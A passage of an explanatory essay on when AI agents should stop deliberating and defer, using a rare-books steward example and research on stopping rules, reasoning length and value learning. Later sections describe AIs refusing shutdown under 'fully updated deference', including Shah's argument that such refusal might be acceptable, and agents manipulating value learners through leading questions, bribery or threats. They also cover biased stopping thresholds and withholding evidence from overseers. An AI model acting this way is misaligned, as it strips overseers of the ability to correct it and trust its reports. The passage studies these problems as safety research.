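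*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that information gain agrees with the one-step value of a computation when the agent's task is to report accurate probabilities under a logarithmic score, but not for decisions in general. Information gain is still a tempting substitute for that value because it doesn't take the stakes into account.

### Measuring how answers improve with time

*Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* defines an *anytime algorithm* as one that returns some answer however much time it gets. Its designers can run it on many sample problems and record how good its answers are after each amount of time. An agent can use this record, called a *performance profile*, to decide when to stop without estimating the value of every thought.

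Suppose the steward's designers have tested it on the papers of other founders whose intentions are known. The table gives its average accuracy after each day of study. As before, the right programme is worth 100, and each day of study subtracts 2.

| Days of study | Chance of choosing the right reading | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 66% | 64 |
| 2 | 76% | 72 |
| 3 | 82% | 76 |
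| 4 | 85% | 77 |
| 5 | 85.5% | 75.5 |

A steward that had to fix its schedule in advance would study for four days, because a fifth day would add only 0.5 to the expected value of its choice, less than the 2 it would lose.

The steward can do better by checking its progress. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, choose the stopping time by monitoring the algorithm while it runs. Their method needs a profile that gives the probability of each later quality *q′* from the present quality *q*. If *U*(*q*, *t*) is the value of acting on an answer of quality *q* at time *t*, the test compares acting now with continuing:

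$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{U(q,t),\; \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q,t)\,V(q',t+1)\Big\}$$

Suppose that in half of the test cases the steward had found a clear passage by the end of the second day. Its accuracy in these cases was 90 per cent and didn't improve afterwards. In the other half, its accuracy was 62 per cent after two days, 74 after three, 80 after four and 81 after five. A steward that checks for a clear passage after two days should stop if it has found one, for a net value of 86, and otherwise study until the fourth day, for a net value of 72. The average is 79, compared with 77 for the fixed schedule. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the check itself reduces the net value by less than 2.

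A profile of how accuracy improves with time can mislead an agent if the new problem differs from those in the sample. Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort*, simulated a series of choices based on noisy evidence. When the evidence was weak, doubling the time spent reduced the error rate only from 40 to 35 per cent. When the evidence was five times as strong, spending 25 per cent more time cut the error rate by more than half. An agent may therefore do best to spend less time on its hardest choices. If the founder's letters contain only faint hints, the steward should not study them for four days just because that schedule worked for founders who wrote more plainly.

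### Deciding how long to think

The steward in this example could save time by checking its progress, but it would have to work out whether the check was worthwhile. That also takes thought, and the steward could ask how much thought to give it. Thorstad (2022) sets out this regress level by level in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. At the lowest level, an agent chooses an action, such as how much to save for retirement. If deliberation takes time or effort, the agent must also choose how to deliberate. That choice takes time or effort too, so the agent needs a method for making it, and so on.

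I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. This natural definition of rationality leads to a regress. Finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent would need a further level of reasoning to do it efficiently, which is why researchers use one-step approximations.

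The stakes limit how many levels of thinking about thinking are worthwhile. Deciding whether to check progress makes a difference of at most 2 to the steward, so thinking about that decision can't be worth more than 2. If every thought uses up at least some fixed amount of value, further levels soon stop being worthwhile. This limit alone doesn't determine where the agent should stop, because estimating the stakes at each level is another task.

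**A fixed rule at the top.** One reply is that an agent can stop at some level without further deliberation by *satisficing*, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. Thorstad attributes this view to the philosopher Jon Elster. Thorstad objects that the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to consider its options, and people often deliberate about both.

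Designers can avoid this difficulty by building in a rule that the agent never reconsiders, such as "study for four days" or a cap on the number of questions. Following the rule takes no thought, but the rule will be wrong for some problems. In the steward's case, the fixed schedule loses at most 2 compared with checking progress, so a more elaborate method could improve on it only slightly.

**Lipman's fixed point.** Lipman asks whether a complete description of the agent's choice could end the regress. The description starts with the available actions and adds every procedure for resolving the agent's doubts about them. These procedures raise new doubts, such as how long a calculation will take, so procedures for resolving those are added as well. If this eventually produces a set that already contains every way of resolving doubts about its own members, another level adds nothing.

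An infinite series of levels, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, generally doesn't reach a fixed point, because a procedure that performs one calculation from each level in turn would belong to none of them. Lipman extends the series using the transfinite numbers of set theory and proves that the extended series reaches a fixed point. The proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many sources of doubt a single calculation can address. The ordinary series is enough if that limit is finite, each calculation has finitely many possible results and the number of steps is bounded.

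At the fixed point, the agent takes whichever option looks best to it, so a theorist can assume that the agent chooses its procedure optimally and still treat its rationality as limited. The result is less useful to an agent deciding when to stop, because the theorist, not the agent, carries out the construction, and the proof doesn't show how to find the set. The option that looks best to the agent may also be badly wrong. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

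Thorstad doubts that transfinite levels are very relevant to the problems limited agents face, and would instead judge each level separately. A person may be able to act on only the first few levels, and the best solution at the twelfth may be to do nothing. On this view, an agent can be right to stop thinking and still act irrationally. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Thorstad argues that a sensible policy of not double-checking every quick answer will sometimes allow such mistakes.

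**Choosing the whole program.** Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the difficulty to the demand for the best possible deliberation on every single decision. A chess program might find the perfect move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose that designers choose the program that will do best, on average, on a given machine in the situations it is likely to meet. For a machine *M*, the programs it can run *L*_M and the set of environments **E**, an agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs

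$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The program includes its own stopping rule, so the agent doesn't have to decide how long to spend choosing when to stop. For the steward, two such programs are "study for four days", which is worth 77, and "study for two days, then check", which is worth 79 minus the value lost by checking.

Russell and Subramanian find the best programs for a simple machine that has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total loss over its running time.

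When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running only the one with the highest quality. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Running only the third procedure gives an expected quality of 0.21, because it finishes in time in 30 per cent of cases. Running all three, starting with the quickest, gives 0.25, even though the third never finishes before the deadline.

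Under bounded optimality, the designers decide how long the agent should think, instead of the agent itself. They must search for the best program and predict the situations the agent will face. That effort is worthwhile for a mail-sorting machine, one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, because the machine will use the program on many letters. The approach helps less with a decision as unusual as the steward's, for which the designers may have few comparable cases.

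### How reasoning models respond to more thinking

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Researchers measure the chain's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can compare a model's answers at different lengths. The clearest evidence on how length affects answers comes from mathematics and factual questions, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

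More thinking often helps, but how much depends on the task and the model. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, compared low, medium and high settings for how much a model thinks. Moving from low to medium raised quantitative reasoning scores by 0.37 on its ability scale, and moving from medium to high added another 0.22. For spatial and intuitive tasks, the gain fell from 0.42 at the first step to about 0.12 at the second. For tasks involving constraints, it rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.21, so the gains don't always shrink at each step.

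*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that more reasoning improved one model's grading of proofs but not another's. When Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens on 200 proofs, the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten of its verdicts changed, but its overall agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 84 per cent at its highest. Measuring how extra reasoning affects one model is therefore a poor guide to when another should stop.

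Thinking can help a model solve problems about when to stop. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model with thinking switched on chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases, compared with 74 when it answered immediately. More effort also delayed some answers, and the share that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8 per cent at low effort to 91.1 per cent at high effort. The problems were calculations with known payoffs and didn't require the model to interpret anyone's values.

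### When longer thinking makes answers worse

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than correct ones. The second finding alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, since difficult problems could cause both.

Experiments that force a model to continue give more direct evidence. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a common method, which is to replace the marker that ends a model's reasoning with the word "Wait". *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used similar prompts on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3 to 70.3 per cent as the average length grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. However, "Wait" may suggest to a model that its answer is wrong, so the fall may partly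 reflect the prompt rather than the extra thought.

Longer reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer, and its researchers had to design new tasks to find the conditions that cause a decline. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes wasteful reasoning, which leaves the answer correct, from reasoning that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Stopping sooner saves time in both cases but improves the decision only in the second.

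Longer thinking can't supply missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning led models to attempt more questions they couldn't answer correctly. In one example, gpt-oss-20b began by expressing uncertainty, then grew more confident as it repeated a false answer and invented supporting details. A steward could similarly grow more confident in an unsupported interpretation of letters that never mention scanning.

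### Applying written principles and moral judgments

Fewer experiments test how models reason about values. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) introduced SpecBench, a benchmark that measures how well models follow written rules about behaviour and safety in five kinds of situation. Models followed the rules better when they deliberated before answering. A method called Align3, which has the model reflect on the rules in stages, improved adherence with little extra computation. Following such rules is closer to the steward's task than mathematics is. But a benchmark's rules must be clear enough to grade answers against, so it mainly tests whether a model applies a rule, not whether it can tell which of two readings the rule's author meant.

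*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined models whose actions departed from their own stated moral judgments. Before choosing, each model used up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Reasoning about the stakes moved the choices of both models tested closer to their own judgments than restating the situation did, so the content of their thinking mattered, not only its length.

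Under the limit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished its reasoning in 90 per cent of runs, but OLMo-3-Instruct finished in only 8 per cent and otherwise had to choose partway through. When the researchers compared these forced choices with choices made after up to 2,048 tokens, the decision was the same in 12 of 16 scenarios. In the other four, it changed in both directions, so more thinking didn't consistently favour one kind of choice. The experiment also measured agreement with the model's own judgment, which could be a misreading of what people want.

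### Teaching a model when to stop

Several methods train a stopping rule instead of setting a fixed limit. *OS-Pruner* (2026) treats the end of reasoning as an optimal stopping problem. After each step, a small added component gives a probability of stopping. It is trained to balance the benefit of more reasoning directly against the added length, with a reward for accurate answers and a penalty for length. Many earlier methods instead stop at a fixed level of confidence.

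*Settle* (2026) trains a model to end its reasoning once its answer has stopped changing, rather than at the first correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 7.0 percentage points higher than the original model with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and used 6.8 per cent fewer tokens. It also scored 6.2 points higher than a model trained to imitate shortened reasoning of almost the same average length. A learned stopping rule can therefore make much better use of a given amount of thinking than a uniform cap, which cuts off hard and easy problems at the same point.

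*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) suggests that stopping early can improve accuracy only slightly over full-length reasoning. The researchers applied stopping rules to reasoning that models had already produced. A perfect rule, which knew the correct answer and stopped at the best moment, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.5 points for one with 7 billion, while saving 39 per cent of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules they tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while saving tokens. Those that saved tokens lowered accuracy by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

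The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. *Settle* reports its gains over capped reasoning and other trained models, whereas *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* compares stopping early with letting the same reasoning run to its end. Both papers concern problems with a correct answer that researchers can check. Designers often have no such answer to train on when a model interprets its values. They could still train the model to stop when its interpretation no longer changes, but, like a test of resilience, this wouldn't detect whether the model was stuck on its first interpretation.

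## Errors in judging that enough is known

A steward whose interpretation has stopped changing may still be wrong, even if it has reasoned perfectly. If 1,000 stewards followed the best rule in the running example, which is to commit at a lead of 3, about 73 would carry out the wrong programme. Those 73 could not tell from their calculations that they were wrong, because all 1,000 would have stopped at the same probability of being right, 0.927. Waiting for a lead of 5 would reduce the errors to about 14, but the extra questions would lower the average net value from 79.9 to 74.3, so the steward accepts the higher risk of error.

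### Mistakes that never come to light

An agent can make the same choice many times and never discover that it is mistaken. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows this for a seller who can charge one of several prices, doesn't know how demand depends on price, and learns only from what customers do. The seller is like a gambler choosing between two slot machines, who can learn about a machine only by playing it. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth, because experimenting costs money and at some point stops being worthwhile.

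Suppose the steward mends torn pages with a familiar glue that works 60 per cent of the time. A new glue's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and each repair counts 10 per cent less than the one before. The steward should try the new glue, because a success would raise its estimated success rate to 67 per cent and could improve every later repair. If the first attempt fails, the estimate falls to 33 per cent, and a second attempt would produce 0.27 fewer successful repairs on average than using the familiar glue. Even if the second attempt revealed the exact success rate, that knowledge would add the equivalent of only 0.19 successful repairs later. The steward should therefore return to the familiar glue for good, although there is a 16 per cent chance that the new one is better and further repairs with the familiar glue cannot show whether it is.

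*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows how an agent can keep acting and still learn nothing. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the probability that a customer buys at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and at a price of 1 both curves give one half. If the seller always sets the price it expects to earn most from the next customer, it will charge exactly 1 when it assigns a probability of two thirds to the second curve. Each customer is then equally likely to buy under either curve, so the seller's belief never changes and it keeps charging 1. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller continues to earn 8 per cent less than it could if the first curve is correct, or 6 per cent less if the second is.

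This seller looks only one customer ahead, but McLennan found in 1984 that a seller who plans optimally over an endless future can also get stuck at an uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues prove that two modified policies, which avoid such prices, keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

A commitment about values can be just as uninformative. After the steward seals the books away, their good condition won't show that the founder wanted them sealed. Likewise, an AI that stops asking people what they want may learn nothing from its own actions that would correct a mistake.

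### When the answers share a mistake

The steward's probabilities have been accurate so far, but they would not be if the trustees' errors were connected. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all the trustees lean the wrong way, perhaps because they misunderstood the same speech by the founder. In that case, each trustee would be right with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7.

More answers can't reveal this. If the founder cared about the objects and the trustees lean the wrong way, each will favour the contents with probability 0.7. They would do exactly the same if the founder cared about the contents and they lean the right way. A long series of answers therefore shows the steward which way the trustees lean, but never whether they are right to. If *p*ₘ is the steward's usual probability at a lead of *m*, the true probability that the leading reading is right is

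$$0.8\,p_m + 0.2\,(1-p_m) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p_m$$

This can't exceed 0.8, however large the lead.

| Commit at a lead of | Probability if the steward ignores the shared error | True probability | True net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.620 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.707 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.756 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.780 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.791 | 54.9 |

The best lead falls from 3 to 2 because only 60 of the 100 points now depend on the answers. Each answer is therefore worth less but still takes as much to obtain. A 14 per cent chance of a shared error would be enough to lower the best lead to 2.

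A steward that ignores the shared error loses only 1.0 by asking too many questions, but its overconfidence can do much more damage when it has other options. At a lead of 3, it values committing at 92.7, so it would refuse to pass the decision to the reviewer from the earlier example, who is right 90 per cent of the time and whose help has a net value of 85. Committing is actually worth 75.6, so the steward should hand over the decision if the reviewer doesn't share the trustees' mistake. If the wrong programme lost 300 instead of being worth 0, the steward would expect 70.8 from committing but would average 2.5, far less than the 40 from ordinary storage.

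Because the trustees may share an error, the steward also has reason to look for a different kind of evidence. At a lead of 3, finding a letter in which the founder settled the matter would be worth 24.4, while the overconfident steward calculates only 7.3. If searching for the letter cost 2, the search would be worthwhile with about an 8 per cent chance of success, rather than the 27 per cent that the overconfident steward would require. The steward could also test the trustees with questions that the founder's will already answers, but this would help only if their mistake affected their answers to those questions too.

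### When the right reading is missing

The agent may also have left the right interpretation off its list. In the earlier case of a founder who cared most about local schoolchildren, trustees asked whether to preserve the books as objects or preserve their contents might well choose the contents, because children need books they can read. That interpretation's lead would grow, the steward's uncertainty would fall, and its belief would become resilient. The steward would then commit under any stopping rule based on those quantities. It might scan the books, close the building and put the files behind a scholars' login, which would leave the schoolchildren without access.

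As with a shared error, more answers can't raise accuracy above a certain limit, and here even perfectly reliable trustees wouldn't help. The steward would do better to ask an open question, such as what the founder would have been most sorry to lose.

Sometimes the answers suggest that something is wrong. Suppose the trustees find neither option convincing and split ten to ten. A steward that knows they are right 70 per cent of the time should be surprised, because an even split has a probability of only 3 per cent under either reading. But Bayes' rule compares the readings on the list only with one another. Since the split is equally improbable under both, the steward's belief returns to one half, as if nothing were wrong. To notice the problem, the steward would have to check separately whether either reading explains the answers well.

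Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, study agents that have ruled out the truth from the start and learn from the results of their own actions. If such an agent settles on one action, that action is best according to whichever of its hypotheses come closest to explaining the action's results. The action may be poor, but its results never give the agent a reason to change it. If the agent also believes that its actions don't affect what it observes, it has some chance of settling on each sufficiently stable action of this kind, whatever its initial beliefs.

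### Who decides when to stop

Even with reliable trustees and a complete list of readings, the steward may care which programme wins. Suppose its training rewarded digitisation, so it would rather scan. It scans as soon as the contents lead by 1, but seals the books away only if the objects lead by 3. Without inventing, hiding or misreporting any answers, it will then scan in 68 per cent of cases instead of 50. If the founder cared about the objects, it will wrongly scan 41 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent under the even-handed rule.

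Brocas and Carrillo analyse this kind of influence in a model where everyone sees the same evidence, but one party decides when to stop collecting it. They call the resulting advantage "rents of public ignorance". In one of their examples, a committee chairman can sway a decision just by choosing whether to continue the discussion or call a vote.

Overseers who checked the biased steward's figures would find them correct. When it scans at a lead of 1, it reports a probability of 0.70, and scanning is right in 70 per cent of those cases. The fault lies in its uneven thresholds, which overseers can correct by requiring the same lead for either programme.

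### What Bayes' rule protects against

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three protections people may mean when they say that Bayesian methods can cope with an investigator who stops at will. One is that the final probability depends only on the evidence, not on why the investigator stopped. Three answers on one side and none on the other give a probability of 0.927 whether the steward planned to stop there or just liked the result. Another is calibration, which means that an agent is right in 70 per cent of all the cases where it stops at a probability of 0.70.

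The remaining protection limits how often an agent can become confident of something false. D. Kerridge proved a general version in 1963, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose two readings start at even odds and an agent keeps asking until the false one reaches 95 per cent. The answers it has received must then be at least 19 times as probable under the false reading as under the true one. The probabilities of all the answer sequences that could bring the agent to that point add up to at most 1 under the false reading, so they add up to at most 1/19 under the true one. A false reading that starts at even odds therefore reaches 95 per cent at most 1 time in 19, however the agent chooses when to stop.

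More generally, if the true reading has an initial probability π(*T*) and the false ones together have π(*F*), the probability that the agent stops with the true reading at or below *p* is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(T)}$$

The limit is weaker when the agent starts out biased toward a false interpretation. If the agent initially gives that interpretation a probability of 80 per cent, the probability could reach 95 per cent in as many as 4 cases out of 19.

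The steward first passes 95 per cent at a lead of 4. The probability that a false reading ever gets that far ahead is (3/7)⁴, or 3.4 per cent, which is within the limit. If scanning was wrong, a steward determined to scan but required to show 95 per cent confidence first would fail 96.6 per cent of the time. It could still keep asking forever, so its overseers would need a deadline. Conventional significance tests lack this protection. As Fowlie notes, a researcher who keeps collecting data can eventually make a true hypothesis look as improbable as desired.

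These guarantees assume that the agent's starting probabilities are right, including its beliefs about how reliable each answer is. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested calibration in 2014 by simulating 40,000 experiments, each ending when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The calculated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true, but Rouder's simulations drew the truth from the same distribution that the calculations assumed. De Heide and Grünwald varied the simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017) and found that the match can fail when researchers choose starting probabilities for convenience, as they usually do. De Heide and Grünwald think that only someone whose starting probabilities represent real beliefs fairly well can fully rely on the match.

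An AI's designers may have no better basis for the starting probabilities it gives to each reading. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the trustees lean the wrong way and the steward ignores that chance, a false reading will eventually reach a lead of 4 in about 23 per cent of cases, more than four times the supposed limit of 1 in 19.

### Influencing the answers

The agent may also be able to change what people say. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent learning its values already has some values, and these may give it a reason to interfere with what it learns. It could choose people who are likely to agree with it, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel that carries their answers and write the answers itself.

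In Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing people is right. The agent can also ask which is right before acting. If it doesn't ask, it will choose the three deaths, which have an expected value of 1.5.

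| How the agent evaluates asking | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Judges its later action by its present, divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Judges its later action by the value the answer shows to be right | 2 | 1.5 |
| As in the second row, but it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent makes an error that designers can easily build in by accident. It expects to bake a cake half the time, but it gives the cake only half its value because it is still undecided now. It does the same with the deaths, so it prefers not to ask. In the second row, the agent doesn't make this error, so asking is worthwhile.

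In the third row, the agent can predict that people will say "cake", yet it remains undecided until they say it. It therefore avoids asking, so that it can keep counting deaths as possibly good. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have tried just as hard to get the same answer, even if it had to give something up to get it.

Armstrong's solution is a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*, which resembles the martingale property for beliefs. An agent's choice of action must not be able to change, on average, the probability it assigns to a value being right. For example, if the agent knows that people will say "cake", it should already believe that cake is the right value.

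This is not quite enough. Suppose the agent could make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. It has heard that someone reliable would say, "the right value is the harder one to satisfy". Hearing this wouldn't change the average probability of either value, but would reduce the agent's expected value from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact *h*. With *C*(*u*) for the claim that value *u* is right, and *a* for any action, it is

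$$E[P(C(u)\mid h,a)] = P(C(u)\mid h)$$

The steward of the rare books meets this condition as long as it treats the trustees' answers as evidence about what the founder wanted. Suppose its designers instead defined the right programme as whichever one a trustee names, with scanning worth 100 if named and sealing worth 60. One trustee, a retired librarian, would name scanning with probability 0.9, and another, a bookbinder, with probability 0.1. The steward would expect 96 from asking the librarian and 64 from asking the bookbinder, so it would ask the librarian. A steward trying to discover what the founder wanted would learn little from asking either, because it could already mostly predict their answers.

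Armstrong acknowledges that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the full condition, which may also be too strict to be useful. As an alternative, Armstrong describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from value *u* to value *v*, it receives a compensating constant:

$$u \;\to\; v - E(v) + E(u)$$

Here *E*(*v*) is what the AI expects to achieve under the new value after the change, and *E*(*u*) is what it would have achieved under the old value without the change. Suppose a steward expects 80 from scanning, and a change of values would leave it expecting 60 from sealing the books. The formula would add 20, so the steward would expect 80 either way and have no reason to prevent or encourage the change.

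Such an agent also has no reason to protect its ability to learn. It might dismantle the system that updates its values if it needed the parts, or build other agents that lack such a system. It would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present values. Indifference doesn't ensure that the values the agent ends up with are good, either.

### Fully updated deference

An agent can learn honestly, without influencing anyone, and still stop listening too soon. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raises it as an objection to relying on the reasoning behind the Off-Switch Game. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* describes a case in which people tell an AI to shut down because they know more about its true goal, and the AI refuses because it has already learned enough.

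An AI can have a reason to avoid being shut down even while it is still uncertain which of several goals is right. It may expect people to pursue the right goal better than it could at present, but expect to do better still by staying switched on, watching people until it has learned the goal, and then pursuing it more effectively than they can.

An AI would have no reason to defer to people if it believed that their behaviour revealed nothing about the right goal, because it would have no reason to expect them to serve that goal better than it would. Designers therefore couldn't keep the AI deferring by making it believe that it can't learn the goal from people. If the AI were sure that nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it would pursue a weighted average of the possible goals.

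*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the related point that an agent is cautious because it expects to learn something, not because it is uncertain. For example, if the last trustee died when the lead was 1, the steward would still think there was a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, but it would commit at once because waiting could no longer help.

This matters only if the AI has learned the wrong goal, which could happen if its method of learning was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it can still learn from people, but only about a detail of the wrong goal.

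A steward that ignores the possibility of a shared error can overrule a sound objection. Suppose scanning has a lead of 3, and an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the trustees, tells the steward that scanning is wrong. If the steward ignores the possibility of a shared error and treats the objection as one more piece of evidence, its odds in favour of scanning will fall from 12.7:1 to 1.4:1. That is a probability of 0.59, so it will still favour scanning. If it allows for a shared error, the probability will be 0.26, and it will change its mind.

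Correcting how an AI learns may be no easier than correcting what it has learned. An AI that trusts its method of learning will expect any other method to lead it to worse choices, so it will have the same reason to resist either correction.

### Three replies

Ivan Vendrov argues that MIRI's example is a weak objection to building AIs that are uncertain about human values, because the AI in it gives no probability to the goal that humans really have. If the true goal were on the AI's list and the AI could pursue every goal on the list better than humans, it would be right to think that shutting down was a mistake. Vendrov therefore sees two separate difficulties, neither of which is really about deference. One is giving the AI suitable starting beliefs, and the other is keeping its beliefs accurate when developers have more incentive to make it effective. Vendrov concedes that the approach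 may only move the hard part of alignment into defining those starting beliefs.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also accepts that an AI designed to help people might refuse to be switched off, and thinks this could be what people would want, just as parents who wanted the best for an angry toddler would not obey if it wished them dead. Shah expects a well-designed AI to spend a very long time learning. With billions of years to use what it learned, it could reasonably spend a thousand years on one bit of information about human values, if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the outcome. But Shah doesn't regard the approach as a solution, because nobody knows how to specify the range of possible values or how human behaviour reveals them, and a slight mistake in either might still be disastrous.

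Paul Christiano gives the objection more weight. Many researchers hoped to make AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, so that they wouldn't need a method that learns human values correctly. Christiano thinks the objection shows that uncertainty about values can't remove this need, since an AI that has learned all it can will be only as good as the method it used to learn. The approach could still be useful if AI won't reach that point for a long time, or if research on human psychology improves quickly enough to keep each generation of AI acceptable. Christiano reports that Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed the approach, holds roughly the second view.

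The three largely agree that an AI with a sound method could safely stop deferring, and that one with an unsound method would stop just as confidently. They differ mainly over whether deference was supposed to protect people from an unsound method. If it was, the objection succeeds, because an AI that defers only to learn can't provide that protection.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that deference can also fail long before the AI has learned everything. In a version of the Off-Switch Game with 100 rounds, the AI proposes an action in the first round and the human tells it to shut down. The AI learns that she dislikes that action, but it has 99 rounds left to propose another, so it does nothing for one round instead of shutting down. Letting her say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because "shut down" then means that she doesn't want the other action either. Human error and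 the burden of answering questions can also lead the AI not to defer. According to the paper, however, an AI that disobeys in these cases usually pauses or waits for more information and seldom takes the action she rejected.

### Keeping some probability in reserve

As a possible safeguard, the agent could keep some probability for interpretations it hasn't thought of. This has no effect unless one of its options would be reasonable under them. If the steward reserved 10 per cent for a reading under which scanning and sealing were both worth 0, both would lose a tenth of their value and their comparison would stay the same. The best lead would still be 3.

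The reserve matters when the steward can turn to someone who might recognise the missing reading. At a lead of 3, a reserve of 10 per cent would reduce the value of committing from 92.7 to 83.4, so it would be better to pass the choice to the reviewer, which is worth 85. The same would be true of any reserve above about 8 per cent.

The right way to adjust the reserve as answers arrive is hard to determine. Suppose the steward assumes that trustees would answer at random if the right reading were missing. Three answers in favour of scanning would then lower the reserve from 10 to 7 per cent, and committing would again look better than consulting the reviewer. But if the trustees would in that case choose scanning 70 per cent of the time, because they were thinking of the schoolchildren, the same three answers should raise the reserve to 17 per cent. The steward can't tell which assumption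 is correct without some idea of the reading it has overlooked. A fixed reserve would avoid this problem, but one large enough to make the steward consult the reviewer once would make it do so in every similar case, however much it had learned.

### Requiring consent

Overseers could instead require the agent to get a human's consent before it stops deferring. Because the agent's own confidence would no longer be enough, this would help with any error in its starting beliefs that the human doesn't share. But a human who relied on the same trustees as the agent would approve the same mistakes.

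Consent is also only as reliable as the information it is based on. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models a decision-maker who chooses when to act but relies on a biased agent for information, as a drug regulator relies on a manufacturer's trials. An agent that wants the decision-maker to wait does best by promising to disclose everything after a delay. If it can't commit to that promise and its bias is large, it releases information gradually instead. An agent that wants early action can't credibly promise to stay quiet, so it immediately discloses what it knows, to its own disadvantage. Leaving the timing to a human therefore weakens a biased agent's influence but doesn't remove it.

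The steward could mislead its overseers more crudely by withholding letters. If the trustees were split five to five and it forwarded only three letters in favour of scanning, an overseer who believed there were no others would calculate a probability of 0.927 when the true figure was 0.50. The trustees could prevent this by sending copies of their letters directly to the overseer.

The steward must also accept a refusal. If it asks for consent only because the answer might be informative, the requirement will fail once the steward thinks it knows better, as other forms of deference do. Consent is more dependable when the steward can't act without it, for example if the bank won't release the endowment without the overseer's signature. The steward might still try to obtain the signature by any of the methods Armstrong lists. The requirement also needs a deadline and a default, because the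 paper would crumble if the overseer never signed.

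## When language-model agents ask and when they act

A language-model agent may have to choose between asking and acting many times in a single task. Most research on this choice concerns practical details, such as which flight a user wants to book. The user can usually answer in a few seconds, and it is easy to check afterwards whether the agent did the right thing. The founder's intention for the rare books is harder to find out and harder to check, so the results vary in how well they apply to questions about values.

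### Handing a task to a stronger model

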